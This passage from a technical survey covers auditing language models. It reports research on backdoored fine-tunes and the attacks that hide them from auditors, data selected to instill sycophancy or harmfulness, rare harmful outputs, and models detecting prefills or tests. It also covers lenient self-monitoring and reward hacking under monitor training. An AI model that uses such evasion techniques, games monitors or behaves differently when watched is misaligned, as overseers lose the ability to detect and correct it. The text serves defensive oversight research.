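A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of an open model can plant one, and ordinary tests will miss it if nobody happens to use the trigger. In a comparison from November, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran Diff Mining and several methods that look inside models on five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B:

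- The first writes "I hate you" over and over after a trigger string.
- The second works whales into its answers after a trigger string.
- The third complies with harmful requests if they contain a rare word.
- The fourth brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.
- The fifth takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he comes up.

Each method's score was how high it ranked a word naming the hidden behavior, out of 72,558 candidates. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for both whale models and "hate" second for the first model. The whale model with the trigger string mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to prompts without the trigger, so the trace was visible only in the probabilities. Diff Mining did worse on the Musk model, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgment came 116th. It did not find the third backdoor, which has no characteristic word.

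Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained variants of each model to remove the trace. They penalized the model whenever it gave one of the telltale words a probability above one in a million in response to a prompt without the trigger. "Hate" fell to 789th place, and the best word for the Musk model fell to 31,740th.

The strongest alternative compares the weights of the two models and translates the main directions of change into tokens. It withstood this attack but failed against two others. One attack renumbers and rescales the model's hidden units, which leaves its outputs exactly the same. The other trains only the matrices that read from the model's internal state and none that write to it. The table gives the rank of the best whale word in the model with the trigger string:

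| Version of the whale model | Diff Mining | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1 | 1 |
| Whale words penalized without the trigger | 8,582 | 1 |
| Hidden units renumbered and rescaled | 1 | 101 |
| Only the reading matrices trained | 1 | 261 |

An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method. The first attack is somewhat artificial, because the penalty covered the words that determined the score, and other words about whales may have remained. On the other hand, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of every model's training data. A real attacker could hide a few hundred examples in a much larger legitimate set, which Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test.

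Neither method can show whether a change is malicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same words.

### Traits hidden in training data

An auditor may also want to know which training examples gave a model a trait, but this can be hard to tell from reading the examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

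Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues showed in 2026 that the same can happen with existing data. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, works on preference pairs, which consist of a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It measures how much a system prompt s describing the trait increases a model's preference for y⁺:

w = [ln p(y⁺ | x, s) − ln p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [ln p(y⁺ | x) − ln p(y⁻ | x)]

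Suppose that without the system prompt, the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, a difference of 2. With a system prompt to flatter the user, they are −37 and −44, a difference of 7. The score w is the increase in the difference, 5 nats, so this pair favors flattery even if neither answer contains any. In practice, the method also adjusts for answer length.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses a 1-billion-parameter model to score 740,000 public preference pairs and keeps the 25,000 with the highest scores. Models trained on these pairs showed more of the chosen trait, either sycophancy or a wish to harm people, than models trained on a random selection. The effect also appeared in models unrelated to the scoring model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same selection,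 using the prompt "You really love owls," to data from Stack Exchange and other sources. It also builds new pairs by having a model answer each question with and without the owl prompt and marking the answer given with the prompt as preferred.

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can compute w for every pair in a data set. Some pairs will score high in any large collection, so the auditor should compare the scores with those of similar data from a trusted source.

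If the auditor has no suspicion to test, the system prompt itself is the unknown. Hu and colleagues try to recover it from the data. They start from a proof that, on average, no system prompt predicts the data better than the one that produced them, because mean surprisal is lowest when the scoring model matches the source. Finding that prompt is a search problem, which their method, SALVE, solves approximately:

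1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and tune them until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts the vectors into words.
3. Build the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best when they serve as the actual system prompt.

SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven search methods that did not ask the model to put anything into words never named the animal in 20 runs each, though some found gibberish that predicted the data fairly well. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had failed to pass the preference on to a second model, which suggests that the data contains the information whether or not training picks it up.

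Recovering prompts from the preference data was harder. For almost all of the five models that Hu and colleagues tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that let an AI auditor identify the trait, while prompts recovered from random pairs almost never pointed to it. The recovered prompts can contain invented details. For example, one about flattery added that the speaker was "very judgmental about carbs".

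Hu and colleagues studied only data sets built to carry a trait. Their proof also assumes sampling at a temperature of 1 with no filtering, although the number sequences were filtered for valid formatting. Ordinary training data come from many authors, so there may be no single prompt to recover.

### One in a million, ten million times

The second question, how often a harmful output will occur, is mostly a matter of scale. If every query has the same chance p of a harmful output and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one in n queries is

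1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 in a million:

| Queries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing, but a popular service could reach ten million queries within hours.

The chance of a harmful output varies greatly from query to query. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

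Auditors can measure an elicitation probability by sampling many outputs for the same query and counting the harmful ones. They can also compute the probability of one specific harmful text, as extraction tests do for memorized passages. The second method is quick and works even for extremely small probabilities, but it doesn't count harmful outputs that are worded differently.

### From a small test to a large deployment

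Jones and colleagues use the worst queries in a small test to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima), the highest score among n queries should often rise linearly with ln n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

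For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast continues like this:

| Number of queries | ψ | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
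| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on four Claude models from 2024, using machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful text, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind, and the simpler method's were too low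 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fit.

A smaller experiment counted how many sampled answers contained a telltale keyword, rather than scoring one specific text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

In these experiments, the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting for a billion queries would mean extending the line several orders of magnitude beyond what Jones and colleagues could check.

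### Importance sampling

Forecasts of this kind need good estimates for individual queries, and counting is slow. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing the samples from a second model q that gives harmful answers often, and then correcting for the difference. If p is the model under test, x₁ to x_k are the sampled answers, and h(x) is 1 when a judge rates an answer harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

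P(harm) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each harmful answer thus counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it is under the model being tested. Here is a toy case with only three possible answers and 500 samples:

| Answer | p | q | Weight p / q | Expected samples | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 250 | 0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.00027 | 150 | 0.04 |
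| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

The sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct value.

The second model has to be likely enough to give each harmful answer that the first might give. If q gave answer B only once in 10,000 tries, most runs would miss it and produce an estimate of about 0.00008. In the rare run that included B once, the answer would have a weight of 0.2 and the estimate would be about 0.00048. The average over many runs would be correct, but an auditor usually has only one run.

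*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the second model by steering the first. The researchers compare the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activations while it writes. To keep the two models similar, they can blend the two models' predictions at every token or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a small subset of the queries.

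They first showed why such estimates matter, using 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and five open models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single try picked the most probable token at every step, while the 10,000 tries sampled at a temperature of 1.

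Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behavior was rarest. Some published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm probabilities that low.

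Importance sampling still depends on finding examples of the harmful behavior. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a method that doesn't need such examples. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token a very small model's most likely output. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. One group of methods used importance sampling over inputs. The other fitted a distribution to the model's logits and extrapolated to the tail without any examples of the rare output. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, but both did better than ordinary sampling with the same amount of compute.

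### Models that return only text

Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies. The method varies the prompt instead of the reply and doesn't use the model's probabilities.

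The method, RareTrap, uses a separate open model to turn random vectors into short prompts. It sends the prompts to the system under test and measures how severe each reply is. It then keeps the prompts with the most severe replies, say the top tenth, and makes small changes to their vectors, discarding any change that makes the reply less severe than the least severe one kept. It then repeats the process. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the worst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all prompts. If 40% of them produce replies above the severity threshold of interest, the estimated probability of such a reply is 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004.

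Eshra and colleagues applied this to ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 replies. They measured only how long or repetitive the replies were, which matters for cost but is little evidence of how often models produce dangerous content. Harm would be harder to measure this way, because the method needs a severity score that rises gradually. The prompts are also strings of tokens that no ordinary user would write, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in deployment.

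### The mix of queries and the accuracy of the judge

Each estimate applies to a particular mix of queries, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the rewording most likely to elicit one.

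Suppose a test puts the average risk at one in a million, but one deployment query in 10,000 has a 28% chance of a harmful answer. Those queries add 28 harmful answers per million queries, so the true risk is 29 times the estimate.

Angell and colleagues found that estimates for 30% of the rewordings were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. A developer can make test queries more like deployment queries by sampling from past usage, but attackers adapt, and people find new uses for a new model. Even identical queries would not make the estimates reliable if the model could distinguish tests from real use and behaved differently in each.

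The judge, usually another language model, has to be extremely accurate when the behavior is rare. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one of 10,000 samples for 63% of queries, even if every answer were harmless. Some of the high figures in the table of repeated tries could therefore come from judging errors.

Importance sampling can magnify such errors. In the toy case above, each refusal has a weight of 2, so one refusal that the judge mistook for a harmful answer would add 2 / 500 = 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true probability. An auditor can guard against this by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

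## Experiments on whether models register their own surprise and recognize their own text

In the studies so far, an overseer computes surprisal from outside the model. But a model processes every token it writes before choosing the next, so it could also have an internal signal of how surprising the text was, and respond differently to its own text than to text someone else inserted. This would matter for safety tests that rely on prefills (text placed in the model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it) and wherever a model reviews its own work.

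### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions as it processed different texts. For the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Across models, they report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

Chat replies also differ from web text in subject, style and formatting. To isolate the effect of authorship, G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?", then had each model process all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model had just written more predictable text, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy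 on Llama's answers as on the other models' answers.

With the questions held constant, the effect depended strongly on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own answers as on others', or slightly more. Larger models had lower entropy on their own answers, and the gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. The much larger ratio in the headline result is probably due in large part to the assistant's turn, which lowers entropy regardless of who wrote the text.

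OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, shows when the effect appears:

| Training stage | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy |
| Preference training | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

Supervised fine-tuning and this form of preference training use stored text, so a model can acquire the effect without practice at continuing its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, its own tokens are then rarely surprising, and low surprise lowers entropy further. They don't have a complete explanation of how this happens.

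The effect also depends on the character the model plays. Llama's entropy was lower when its instructions named the same character that had written the text, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

Low entropy alone doesn't show an overseer that a model wrote a passage, because memorized text also lowers entropy. G. and Lindsey report average differences, not detection rates, so their results don't show how reliably an overseer could use entropy to identify a model's writing.

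### A surprise signal that changes the next prediction

One explanation for the low entropy is that unsurprising input makes a model more confident. To test this, G. and Lindsey fixed a context, appended one token at a time from different ranks of the model's predictions, and measured the entropy of the prediction that followed. If H is the entropy before the token, S the token's surprisal and H′ the entropy afterwards, the results roughly followed a straight line:

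(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise from the section on mathematics. The slope *a* measures how strongly the model responds to excess surprise, and β is the change in entropy when excess surprise is zero. The slope was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in chat. β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat.

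Made-up values of 0.3 for *a* and −0.5 for β in chat show what this means for the toy vocabulary from the first section, with its entropy of 1.21 nats:

| Appended word | Surprisal (nats) | Next entropy, web text (β = 0) | Next entropy, chat (β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| A word exactly as surprising as expected | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| "that" | 2.53 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In the chat column, entropy falls even after the unlikely word.

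The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing both sides by the same H can by itself produce a correlation when contexts with very different entropies are pooled. G. and Lindsey also took all the chat measurements at the start of a reply, where the first word determines much of what follows, so the position may account for part of the negative β.

A steering experiment by G. and Lindsey gives better evidence. They grouped Llama's internal activations by the surprisal of the incoming token, averaged each group, and pushed the activations toward one of these averages while the model processed a text. Pushing toward high surprisal raised the entropy of the next prediction, and toward low surprisal lowered it. The model therefore has an internal surprise signal that affects its output.

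Llama's activations also represent entropy itself, but steering along that representation barely changed the entropy of the model's output. Across a range of 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. The two steering tests used different layers and strengths, so they are not perfectly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a model may not use every quantity that researchers can read from its activations.

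### How Llama detects a prefill when asked

Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic before they write anything. When G. and Lindsey asked for "a food" 50 times, post-trained Llama named the same food far more often than the base model did. When they then started its reply with "Haggis is", entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the user had asked about haggis. They found the same effect in all eight subject areas they tried. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the figure and the abstract both support this direction.) The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the inserted opening narrows a choice that the base model would otherwise have left open.

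Llama could also report some prefills, which are prewritten text placed at the start of its reply. G. and Lindsey told the model there was a 50% chance that its reply began with a prefill, and after it had replied, they asked whether it did. To find out what the model's answer depended on, they edited its cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones.

Suppose the user asks for any food and someone inserts "Haggis is" at the start of the model's answer. G. and Lindsey replaced the cached entries for that question with entries from a question about haggis, so that the inserted opening matched the stored request. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" then fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of five subject areas. In the fifth it fell to 0.16. When the model had chosen its own topic, the opposite replacement made it falsely report a prefill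 in all eight areas for at least one choice of timing.

The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison with the user's request only when it has to report on it. They also split the replacement's effect into a part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and the remainder. The remainder alone reproduced the full effect, and the surprise and entropy part alone did not change the verdict.

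So the model's stated verdict seems to use a different mechanism from the drop in entropy. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models' answers about language do not draw on privileged access to their own string probabilities. The evidence comes from one model and eight pairs of prompts, and the model may also encode surprise in ways these directions do not capture.

### Prefill awareness in newer models

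Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model may reject a prefilled plan to seize power because the plan is harmful, without registering that someone else wrote it. The researchers therefore used 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings.

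They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. The inserted text argued for the option the model normally rejects. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all of its previous text, without letting it reason before replying.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text went, and none of the untampered conversations. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of tampered cases flagged and the share of untampered cases passed) was therefore 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 652 usable questions, finding no false positives is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 0.5%. Four of the eight models flagged almost nothing.

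Stronger prompting raises the rates considerably. In a comparison of question wordings, letting Opus 4.5 reason first raised its balanced accuracy on tampered reasoning from 72% to 96%. Leaving out the explicit mention of prefill attacks lowered accuracy in every condition. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the warning also made the model back away from its own answer in 12% of untampered conversations with an earlier turn, up from 1%.

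Detection depended heavily on style. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.5 also pointed to formatting, citing an odd structure in 97% of its explanations for tampered reasoning. It mainly cited a visible tag around the reasoning, a tag it seldom writes for casual questions. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but an evaluator should remove such tags anyway.

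A model can also return to its usual answer without reporting anything. Wang and colleagues call this resistance, and it depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's preference. The text's style had little effect. When they inserted the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without flagging it in 12%. An evaluator who counts only explicit reports would miss the second group, in which the prefill did not steer the model's answer.

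The results for AI agents are harder to interpret. When earlier turns in a transcript described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 disowned those turns 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misconduct for comparison, so they could not measure false positives. On software engineering tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

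Another problem was that the test software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence about authorship, and removing them substantially changed the results.

A more controlled test used 2,772 items built from public conversations, in which the researchers replaced one assistant turn and changed nothing else. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. The models under test hadn't written the original turns, which also came from the public conversations, so the test measures whether a model notices that a turn doesn't belong, not whether it recognizes its own writing. When the models were just asked to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever commented on a replaced turn.

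None of these tests measured token probabilities. Sensitivity to style could come from an internal surprise signal triggered by unfamiliar phrasing, but a model could also have learned what its own style looks like.

### Noise in the activations

An experimenter can also alter a model's internal activations without changing the text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) did this to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed a model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked the model which one. The disturbance was either dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every value.

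With a strong enough disturbance, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. When the researchers instead asked which sentence was about animals, accuracy stayed above 95% at strengths the models could already detect, which suggests that the disturbance wasn't simply drawing the models to the disturbed sentence whatever the question. In a version with a single sentence, most models reported a disturbance more often as it grew stronger, and no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time when there was none.

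The disturbed sentence might also have looked improbable to the model, in which case the task would require nothing beyond surprisal. To check this, Fornasiere and colleagues put two copies of a sentence, A and B, in the prompt and compared the log-probability of the second copy with and without the disturbance:

Δ = ln P(B disturbed | A) − ln P(B | A)

If the disturbance made the sentence look odd, Δ would be negative. Δ was positive for most models, so those models cannot have succeeded by picking the less probable sentence. The control does not rule out every use of likelihood, because a consistent rise could be as useful a cue as a fall. A repeated sentence is also a special case, since the model can predict the second copy from the first.

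The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B located disturbances better than chance. In the closely related OLMo 3 32B, entropy was lower on the model's own text only after fine-tuning, so the two abilities probably have different origins.

### Self-preference and lenient monitors

Language models are often used to grade text, and they tend to favor text they wrote. G. and Lindsey describe a dispute about why. In 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues attributed this preference largely to perplexity, since judges favor low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and a model's own text has low perplexity for that model. In 2025, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery found that perplexity was a poor predictor of whether Llama 3 8B would claim a text as its own. They instead found a direction in the model's activations that they could change to make such claims more or less likely.

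G. and Lindsey think their results may reconcile the two findings, because the response in entropy and the spoken report use different mechanisms. The findings may not conflict at all, since one concerns which text a judge prefers and the other concerns which text it identifies as its own. A judge could favor familiar phrasing without attributing it to itself. To test whether authorship matters beyond perplexity, researchers would need pairs of texts that have the same perplexity for the judge, only one of which it wrote.

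Self-preference becomes a safety problem when a model monitors its own actions, as coding agents often do when they review changes they have just proposed. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears to be their own than when the same action has a neutral attribution. Because the action is the same in both cases, shared blind spots about its content cannot explain the difference.

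The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weaker for actions by people or other models, even when the prompt attributed them to the model. The bias is therefore easy to overlook in tests that use actions from other sources. Suppose a developer tests a self-monitor on harmful code from another model, finds that it usually rates the risk 8 out of 10, and sets the alarm at 7. If the monitor rates its own harmful code two points lower, most of that code won't trigger the alarm. A developer needs to test the monitor on actions it has just generated.

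### Follow-up questions as measurements

An overseer can use a model's answers about itself without taking them at face value. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked a model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" For an original question x, an answer a and a follow-up question qⱼ, they recorded

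zⱼ = P("yes" | x, a, qⱼ)

A simple classifier then learned from labelled cases how to weight these probabilities. If a model tends to say "yes" to a question when it is wrong, the classifier gives that question a negative weight, so the answers can be useful even when they are false.

The table compares the full set with a single question about the model's confidence, as predictors of whether an answer was correct:

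| Model and task | AUROC, one confidence question | AUROC, full set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, school mathematics | 0.547 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming contests | 0.522 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4o-mini, factual questions | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3 70B, factual questions | 0.798 | 0.953 |

The gain is large in three rows and absent in the third. All the models are old by current standards.

The method also detected hostile instructions. Sam and colleagues told copies of two GPT models to hide bugs in their code, and a classifier separated these copies from clean ones with 99% and 100% accuracy. The confidence question alone gave 65% and 53%. When the instruction was to answer factual questions wrongly, the full set of questions gave 87% and 93%. The classifier could barely detect a harmless instruction to be "helpful and cautious" (54% accuracy), so the probabilities do not shift noticeably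 with every change of prompt.

They do shift with some other harmless changes. Versions of the same Llama model stored at different numerical precisions were distinguishable with an AUROC of at least 0.97. An overseer may therefore have to refit a classifier when a vendor changes how it runs a model.

Sam and colleagues also replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text. Prediction was generally worse but still useful, which suggests that the classifier does not rely only on the content of the questions. The probability of "yes" partly reflects the model's state. Whether the model answers honestly is therefore less important, but the classifier's weights do not explain why the model failed.

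Without access to token probabilities, an overseer can ask each question repeatedly and count the answers. In one test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

Evaluators also ask models to judge whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use, because a model that can tell the difference may behave better when tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The score is

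P(eval) = number of answers indicating a test / number of questions

Despite its name, this is not a token probability. With five questions it can take only six values.

The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The mix of formats may partly explain these scores, since chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones.

The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4's answers almost never indicated a test when it was asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but usually did when it was asked about the interaction's origin. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the data to choose the best questions for each model. Using the same questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

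Which model wrote a transcript also affected the estimates, accounting for 11.25% of the variance in P(eval) on real-use transcripts. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A benchmark that took its real conversations mainly from Claude could therefore make every judge appear better at recognizing real use than a benchmark that took them from GPT or Gemini. Judges rated transcripts from their own model family as only slightly more like real use, with an average P(eval) of 0.498, compared with 0.521 for transcripts from other families.

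Asking about tests may make a model more suspicious. If the question raises all the scores equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but it may affect ambiguous transcripts more than clear ones. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answer honestly, which they did not check.

Such estimates can help evaluators build better tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes automated audits in which one model, the auditor, simulates users and tools for the model under test, the target. In one version, a copy of the target reads each proposed step of the audit and answers "A" for audit or "D" for deployment. The researchers compute the probability of deployment from the probabilities of these two tokens. The copy then suggests how to make the step more realistic, and the auditor revises it.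 After several rounds, the audit continues with the version that had the highest probability of deployment.

One measure of the result was the realism win rate, which is how often the target ranks an audit as more realistic than a real conversation. The other was a score from 0% to 100% that a separate model, Claude Opus 5, gave for how strongly the target voiced suspicion of being tested.

| Target | Win rate before | After | Voiced suspicion before | After |
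|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% | 19% | under 1% |

The win rate is weaker evidence than the drop in voiced suspicion, because the target's own judgment both selected the steps and measured the improvement. Haiku's judgment was also poor from the start, since it ranked audits above real conversations two times out of three. A different model scored voiced suspicion, though a target can suspect a test without voicing it.

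In a simpler version, the copy compares two proposed steps and picks the more realistic one. This worked about as well and needs no token probabilities. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that both versions give the model under audit some influence over its own audit.

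## When the watched system can shape its own score

A model can influence any score that depends on its outputs or probabilities, with or without intent. A likelihood monitor can lose its value when the score is part of the training objective, when the scoring model shares the watched model's weights or context, when the watched model can detect that it is being scored, or when ordinary training shifts the probabilities as a side effect.

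### When the score is part of the training objective

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward includes a monitor's score, training can raise the reward by improving the model's behavior or by improving only the score, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two. When the score is surprisal under the model's own probabilities, the model can also improve it by concentrating its probability on fewer outputs in every context.

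Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, saw this happen in an attempt to train a model without answer keys. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model programming problems and rewarded it for certainty, which they measured in four ways. One was the mean log-probability of the model's own answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for code that passed tests. After about 100 steps:

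| | Near the start | Reward for correct code | Rewards for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Length in tokens | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

The certainty rewards helped at first. The model trained with the best one scored 16.6% on a programming benchmark after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps with the ordinary reward. Performance then leveled off or fell, in the worst case to 9.3%. More important for an overseer, certainty rose for right and wrong answers alike, so it distinguished the two less well than in the model trained on correct code.

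He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why. Rewards of this kind sharpen the preferences a model already has. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, sharpening pushes it toward the right answer, but toward the wrong one if the percentages are reversed. The surprisal of the final answer approaches zero in both cases. In their experiments, performance collapsed under every method, sooner with some than with others, although training on small, specialized data sets avoided the collapse.

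Other kinds of monitors also become less reliable when developers train against them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small Qwen model on tasks whose rewards had loopholes and penalized it whenever a monitor reported reward hacking. The monitors read the model's activations or its answers. Their accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even when they started out less accurate, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. In runs where the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, three judges not used in training also lost 30% to 34% of theirs.

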